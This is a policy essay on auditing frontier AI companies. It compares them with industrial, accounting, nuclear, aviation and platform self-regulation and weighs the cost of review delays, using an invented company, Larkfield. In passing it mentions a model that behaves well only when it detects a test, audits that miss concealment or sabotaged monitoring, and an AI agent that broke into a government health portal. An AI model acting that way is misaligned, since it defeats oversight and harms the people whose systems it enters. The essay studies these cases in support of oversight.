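Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify those who cheated, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

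Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

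- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

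The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Readings of soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but repeat visits found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without being low enough to raise suspicion.

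The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of recruiting better auditors. The Gujarat auditors stayed fairly impartial when honesty no longer lost them business, although Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot be impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

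About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. That makes sense, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

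The result for emissions is less certain than the result for honesty. A few control plants with very high readings increase the estimated effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could secretly pay its auditor more than the fixed fee if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors.

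Nearly a third of the readings in Gujarat were false even though the state already had certified auditors and compulsory rotation. This suggests that certifying AI auditors and rotating them every few years may not be enough to fix AI auditing.

The lesson transfers to AI only in part. Someone else can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but two good evaluators could honestly disagree about whether L5 behaves well only when it detects a test, so it would be hard to pay them for accuracy. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas if an auditor finds a problem at a company that signed the Accord, only the company has to act on it.

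### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, hid enormous debts until it collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had more than $50 million in fees at stake, and it was sometimes checking work it had helped design.

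Concern for its reputation may not keep an auditor honest, despite what defenders of company-paid audits often say. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a reputation worth far more than Enron's fees, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year. But the partners who handled Enron probably had much more to lose from angering Enron than from a small risk of disaster for the whole firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the audits and can fine the auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to be required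 to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay their auditors.

The reform seems to have helped with the conflict over consulting but not with the other problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, the board's inspectors have repeatedly complained about auditors' carelessness and box-ticking that could miss serious problems. Without the board, hardly anyone would know about these failings. Audits still have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company outside the American system, collapsed in 2020 after its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

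An auditor normally promises only "reasonable assurance", but much of the public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud. AI companies could easily encourage the same misunderstanding by announcing that an auditor has "checked" a model.

### The rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid credit-rating agencies to rate their safety. Many investors relied on those ratings. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, much as Larkfield could with its five audit firms. Many top-rated bonds turned out to be nearly worthless.

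Bad forecasting explains some of this, since hardly anyone expected house prices to fall so far across the country. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest money mattered too. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex bonds more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

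In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that a bank could no longer collect free opinions and pay only for the one it liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services the agencies could sell. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to certain bonds, similar to what Duflo and colleagues were testing with auditors in Gujarat at the time, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead. Issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

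### Four levels of AI audit

Even a completely independent auditor can judge only the information it has access to. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost figures are rough guesses, and their dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it can conclude | What it could miss | Feasible | Cost |
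|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through its interface, with some private documents, for a few weeks or months | There are no glaring problems in that system | Undisclosed models, and rules that staff ignore | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some inner workings, sample logs, decision records and staff from several teams, for months | The company followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, and skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
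| AAL-3, high | Every model, system and decision, over several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even determined deception would probably fail | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

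Brundage and colleagues want at least AAL-1 for every frontier company and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. An AAL-1 auditor could accurately report that the public version of L5 is safe while missing a riskier version inside the company. The findings can also go out of date within weeks, because a company may add a tool or relax a filter without changing the model.

Under this scheme, someone other than the audited company must pay an AAL-3 auditor. At the two lower levels, the company can pay, with safeguards. In effect, Brundage and colleagues think that auditors paid by the company they audit can catch mistakes and sloppiness but can't protect much against a company that wants to deceive. This seems right, and it is a serious limit on the Accord.

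Cost is not a good reason for a large company to stop at AAL-1. Secrecy and a shortage of evaluators are harder problems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes, and that Apollo Research has a staff of 15 to 20.

Most evaluations in January 2026 were far from AAL-2, according to the paper's appendix on current practice. They rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and some took days. Companies sometimes updated a model during a test, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. Some published reports did not name the outside testers. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits, although several of its co-authors work at METR and so had an interest in that verdict. The access METR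 has had at Anthropic since October is probably closer to AAL-2.

### Who pays the evaluators

Most AI evaluators are funded by donors, AI companies or both. With either source of funding, a company can withdraw something the evaluator relies on.

| Organisation | Main source of money | What an AI company could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Donors; it accepts free tokens from AI companies but no cash | Tokens, desks and access to models |
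| Accenture, a commercial consultancy | Clients' fees, including Anthropic's | The evaluation fee, access and other business |
| AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits | Donors | Cooperation with its research and trial audits |

Refusing cash doesn't make METR fully independent, because access is a kind of payment too, and Anthropic controls it.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to put evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic was honest to admit this, but it could also have asked the Accord's other signatories to set up a funding pool with it.

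Accenture would easily pass a 10% test because it is so large that one evaluation contract will hardly affect its income. Its other dealings with Anthropic are more worrying. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh report could hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt. Andersen had a similar conflict when it sold Enron consulting alongside its audits. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and a partnership like this one deserves the same attention.

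In their appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, customers in risky sectors such as health care, or a compulsory levy on the industry. Insurers have the clearest reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if a dangerous model passes. The industry could easily afford a levy. Taking 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue alone from the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million, enough for some 30 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price. American listed companies already fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, which is a partial precedent.

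The paper does not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. It asks for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the Accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors.

### Checking the Accord's auditors

Anthropic has already named METR, Accenture and the biological-risk specialist SecureBio as outside evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

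These auditors are credible, and neither company seems to have chosen them for leniency. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because Anthropic invested in it in 2025. This may give it more reason to be too hard on OpenAI than to flatter it, and readers of its findings should know that. METR is less dependent on either company because it works for both, but any problem its methods fail to detect could now be missed at both.

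Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have until the end of the month. The commitments the White House published in December do not require any of the usual remedies for an auditor that depends on the company it audits.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Very few evaluators are qualified, and some have conflicts |
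| Pooled fee | Fear of losing a client's money | Somebody has to collect the money and set the price |
| Fixed term | Dismissal after a bad report | A weak auditor also keeps the job, and may become too friendly |
| Right to publish | Buried findings | Some findings would help attackers or competitors |
| Cooling-off period | Going easy on a future employer | It shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Public "auditor of auditors" | Careless or dishonest audits | It needs legal powers, expert staff and access of its own |

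Random assignment worked well in Gujarat as part of the package of reforms, but dozens of audit firms were available there. If only five organisations can audit a frontier model, and two have ties to Larkfield, choosing at random among the other three would still stop Larkfield from picking the most lenient. It would also give Larkfield's secrets to an auditor it didn't choose, so the auditors would need strict confidentiality rules.

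A body that oversees auditors could introduce something like Gujarat's repeat readings. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to disqualify bad auditors. They suggest it could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To make the nonprofit harder to capture, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would give significant representation to people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

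Some auditors want more rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and calls the gap in the Accord a giant loophole. She discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter accreditation might bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such a market would also benefit the writer, but the prices in Gujarat support the argument, since an auditor who took every reading there could not compete with one who sold a report for $200.

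An auditor of auditors would probably need a new law, but several other remedies need only a contract. Larkfield could give its auditor a three-year term, agree to publish its reasons if it ended the contract early, and limit redactions to material that would help attackers or reveal genuine trade secrets. It could also publish the contract's terms. OpenAI has already published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, so confidentiality is a weak reason to keep the whole contract secret.

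## When has self-policing worked in other industries?

Other companies promised to police themselves before the Accord's six signatories did. American nuclear operators have policed themselves since 1979, and chemical manufacturers since 1989. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the planes then crashed. In 2020, Meta set up an outside board that can overrule its decisions on individual posts.

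| | Nuclear operators | Chemical manufacturers | Boeing's 737 MAX | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard? | The operators' own institute, on top of federal rules | The trade association | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Meta, though the Board also applies human rights principles |
| Who inspected? | Institute staff and engineers from other operators | The companies themselves, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The Board, one case at a time |
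| What happened to a laggard? | A bad grade in front of its peers, dearer insurance and, once, lost jobs at the top | Offers of help | The FAA grounded the plane, after the second crash | Meta must obey on the post but may ignore wider advice |
| What public power stood behind it? | A regulator that can shut a plant | Ordinary environmental law, but nothing that enforced the codes | The FAA, which can ground planes and take back delegated work | None that enforces the Board's rulings |

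### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utilities' chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling, found it much tougher than the makeup of its board might suggest.

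INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks there and graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

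The operators also insure their plants through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which charges less to insure sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none had tried to do.

INPO's reputation for toughness dates from its treatment of Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job, and the company's answers did not satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The process was slow, taking more than three years, but few trade bodies have ever treated a member so severely.

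In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that INPO was strong because another meltdown anywhere could have closed every nuclear plant in the country, so a careless operator threatened all the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) repeats Rees's quotation from INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

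Sharing the losses was not enough by itself to make nuclear operators police themselves, though. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that since 1975 federal law has made every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant. But the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after one of them had an accident.

By 2011 the nuclear industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and had cut its rate of radiation accidents by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period and every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way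 through the reactor's lid.

The arrangement is now under some strain. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another said it was too early to commit, which is reasonable for a company that hasn't built anything yet. But the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the new companies don't join, the government will be cutting its inspections partly because of INPO's, even though INPO doesn't inspect those companies.

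### The chemical industry's codes

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

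King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size. About 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990, and 160 did by 1996.

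The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar firms to begin with. The whole industry then cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that test had little statistical power because it relied on the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. So the study doesn't show that Responsible Care made firms worse, but it provides no evidence that joining made them cleaner.

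In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their 2013 study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They also found no average reduction across 2,735 plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants.

The codes seem to have done more to reduce accidents than emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimates that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller figure, about two-thirds of an accident, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One plausible reason the codes might reduce explosions but not emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's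 own plant and appears on the news, while slightly higher emissions do neither.

Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005, but this doesn't seem to have fixed its obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Studies like these can miss a small improvement. But the certifiers mainly checked that a company had a proper management system, so a dirty plant with good paperwork could pass. The Accord's auditors could easily end up checking mainly management systems too.

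Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. Investors may have been right to worry less about accidents. But the programme also gave each company less of a stake in how the others behaved, without making members any cleaner. If the Accord calms investors and legislators before it changes how the companies behave, the companies will have less reason to make it work.

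### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work. Congress required it to run a formal programme for this. In 2011 the oil spill commission, in the same chapter that praised INPO, called the FAA's use of engineers on Boeing's payroll a good example of government and industry sharing experts. The commission had some reason to say so, because flying had become much safer. By late 2016 the FAA had left 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

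The plane had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. The US transport department's watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crash followed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

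The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated, told Good Morning America that the plane was "compliant and not safe". Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, and the FAA had the legal power it needed. But the people who understood MCAS best worked for Boeing, and some of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf did not feel free to do them properly. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

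Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for this work and assign that employee an adviser at the agency. Manufacturers must disclose critical systems like MCAS, and managers who interfere with the checking can face fines.

The FAA had also taken back the final check on each new MAX in 2019, but this did not prevent the next accident, in January 2024, when a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. Bolts had been left off at the factory, which a final check can miss. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternate weeks, and their findings were similar. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026. A trial like this is a sensible way to decide whether a company has earned more trust,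 although Boeing knew it was being tested and may have been more careful than usual.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the Board's members and is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. This is better than a yearly audit fee, though Meta still decides whether to add more money.

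Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the Board's policy advice but must respond publicly within 60 days. In 2023 the Board ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and advised it to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

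The Board has made more than 300 recommendations and says that Meta has carried out, or is working on, about three-quarters of them. Some have helped users. For example, Meta now tells people more clearly which rule they broke. But a company can reach a high rate by refusing only the recommendations that are hard to carry out. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board. The Board later complained that Meta had acted hastily.

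An AI company could copy the trust fairly easily, but it would be much less keen to give a board like this a binding vote on launches, because each launch matters far more to its business than any single post matters to Meta's.

### What AI companies have in common with nuclear operators

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", which fits all four cases rather well. The NRC was an outsider, and INPO told it when a plant had serious problems. The FAA was an outsider with plenty of power, but nobody had properly informed it about MCAS. Responsible Care's enforcer was neither well informed nor an outsider, because it was a trade association that relied on members' self-reports. Meta's Board is independent but has little power beyond individual posts. In AI, METR is fairly well informed and state attorneys general have legal power, but neither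 has both the information and the power.

AI has few firms, which makes self-policing easier. The chief executives of all the Accord's signatories could meet in one private room, as INPO's do. But some large developers did not sign, and an American industry group cannot police the Chinese ones. The nuclear start-ups also show that newcomers may see no reason to join.

Trout argues that a disaster at one AI company could turn the public and governments against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the comparison, but it is reasonable for a large disaster. It is weaker for a small one, because AI companies can gain customers from a rival's troubles. A bank that loses faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, while nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and did not gain customers when a neighbouring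 utility was in trouble.

Competition also makes peer inspection difficult. A utility could let a rival's engineers inspect its plant because they were unlikely to learn anything they could use against it. OpenAI would be foolish to give Google's engineers the same access, and competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate. AI companies would therefore need inspectors who don't work for their rivals. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Some of the technical safeguards it considers mean little unless a trusted third party vouches for them.

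AI failures are often invisible, too. When a nuclear reactor shuts down in an emergency, it stops producing electricity, and everybody in the industry soon knows. But the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it. If AI failures are more like emissions than explosions in how visible they are, the chemical studies suggest that voluntary codes will do little about them.

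The threat of public action is real but erratic. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the Trump administration has been "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). A company has good reason to fear a government that does this, but it can't tell how to comply with rules it hasn't seen. The NRC's threat was more useful to INPO because operators knew what could get a plant shut down. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest equivalent, though it is still untested.

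### Does AI change too fast?

The most obvious objection to these comparisons is that AI changes much faster. Nuclear plants stay in one place, use a few well-understood designs and run for decades. INPO could visit every two years without missing much, whereas a frontier AI company might release several models between visits. Even with Boeing's 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s, the regulator failed to keep up with a late change to one piece of software.

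This is a strong argument against certifying a model once and relying on the result. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, therefore want an AI standards body to certify companies' processes and their continuous monitoring instead. INPO offers some support for this approach, since its inspectors look at training, management and safety culture and avoid checklists. But Responsible Care's certifiers also checked processes, and they seem to have achieved nothing measurable. The difference may be that INPO's inspectors also looked at how the plants performed, and a bad grade cost a utility money.

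Inspectors can keep up with quick changes if they are always on site. The NRC stations its own staff at every nuclear plant, and METR has made a start on something similar with its desks at Anthropic, though it lacks the NRC's legal powers. Building an institution that companies fear takes longer. INPO was nine years old when Philadelphia Electric's executives lost their jobs. If the Accord's signatories take as long to act firmly against one of their own, they will do so in 2035.

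## Does outside scrutiny slow innovation, and is the delay worth it?

Outside scrutiny has probably slowed AI very little so far. Evaluators mostly work for a short time before a launch, and a company that dislikes their findings can launch anyway. OpenAI lost more time to its own accident in 2026, when it delayed its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. But oversight strict enough to hold back a launch would take time and money, and many people in the White House and the industry think it would not be worth it.

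### The case for speed

On the day six companies signed the Accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Many founders were delighted. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (ABC News, 2026) describes an investors' event in San Francisco where speakers said the hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. They may be right, but higher profits for those companies are not a reason for anyone else to want less oversight.

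Sam Altman made a more careful argument in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, from the harms he would accept.

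This is hard to reject as a general principle, since people accept deaths from cars and side effects from medicines. The difficulty is who decides how much harm is acceptable. Austin objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman was not arguing against all oversight, however. In July he had supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

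People who want less scrutiny give four main reasons:

- Delay postpones benefits. If a model can help doctors or repair faulty software, people who could have used it lose something every week that it sits in testing.
- China may catch up. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time" and that it needed regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.
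- Small firms suffer most, especially if every state has its own rules. OpenAI has argued that AI at today's level should face few new burdens and no "50-state patchwork".
- Rules go out of date, because the right tests for a model keep changing.

The argument about China is stronger against limits on training than against a review before launch, because a company can keep improving a model internally while outsiders test the version it wants to sell. The size of America's lead also matters. Trump said in September that "we're leading by a lot", and if he is right, the country can wait a few weeks without losing that lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on rivalry over artificial general intelligence, argues that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

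The point about outdated rules can support either side. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". He concluded that voluntary promises are no substitute for "hard law". To keep the rules current, a legislature could require companies to undergo testing and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise them quickly.

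Defenders of scrutiny reply that it helps AI spread, because people won't rely on a product they don't trust. A hospital can't examine a frontier model itself, so a credible outside review might persuade it to buy sooner. This is plausible, but distrust doesn't yet seem to have hurt the industry's sales much. Anthropic still took in tens of billions of dollars during a year of embarrassing incidents.

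The public says it would accept some delay. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Respondents weren't told how long the delay would be or what they would go without, and support might fall if they were. Still, a majority that large makes it difficult to claim that the public shares the White House's priorities.

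### Waiting, paperwork and abandoned projects

Scrutiny can cost a company time, money or a whole project, and these costs vary enormously in size.

Compliance spending is the easiest cost to estimate, and it is small for a large company. If one of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of yearly revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, but 20% from a start-up earning $5 million. The complaint about small firms would therefore be valid if the rules covered them. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in reply to Altman in October, saying the rules the company proposes would apply only to frontier models.

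The audit fee doesn't include the time a company's engineers spend finding records and answering questions, or the cost of complying with several governments' laws. New York reduced the compliance cost somewhat by modelling its law on California's.

Delaying a release for an audit can cost far more than the audit. If a new model brings in $200 million a week, a day's delay costs about as much as 28 audits at $1 million each. A company that cares about speed should worry much more about when testing happens than about what testers charge.

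Abandoned projects are the hardest effect of outside scrutiny to measure, because a model that a company never built has no sales figures. Some would be a real loss, such as a useful medical model that a small team gave up on because the rules were unclear. Others would be what the public wanted from the rules, such as a dangerous project that a company dropped because it couldn't pass a review. An estimate would have to separate the two, which would involve a lot of guesswork about products that don't exist.

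### How long outside evaluators get

Safety testing seems to have become much shorter as competition increased. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, a change that one current tester called "reckless".

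Later that year, METR had more time with GPT-5. The blogger miclchen calculates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and spent three of those weeks on active testing. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. That would be enough time to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model.

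The European Union's code of practice also recommends roughly four weeks, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. If a company gives evaluators access 20 business days before its planned launch, complying doesn't delay the launch. Delays arise only if the company waits until the model is finished to look for evaluators, or if the evaluators find something serious.

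The kind of access evaluators get matters as well as how long they have it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. A week with that material could reveal more than a month of sending questions through the public interface, particularly if a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test.

Some testing has also moved earlier. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. This is OpenAI's own check, not independent scrutiny, but it shows that a company can fit a compulsory test into development. An outside evaluator could in principle take part in the same test.

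Altman told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), "I suspect that from here on, we are going to be paced by" progress on alignment and safety. If he means it, outside testing may add little delay, because his company would already be waiting for its own safety staff.

### The price of three weeks

Larkfield, the invented company, is ready to launch L5. The release is worth $200 million a week to Larkfield and its customers together. An outside review would take three weeks, so the delay would cost at most $600 million. The actual cost would be lower, because some customers would buy L5 later and others would use a rival's model in the meantime.

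Suppose L5 might also cause a disaster costing $50 billion. The review would break even by reducing the chance of that disaster by 1.2 percentage points, since 1.2% of $50 billion is $600 million. For example, L5 might have a 3% chance of causing the disaster without a review, and the review might have a 40% chance of finding the fault and getting Larkfield to fix it. The review would then reduce the risk by 40% of 3%, or 1.2 percentage points.

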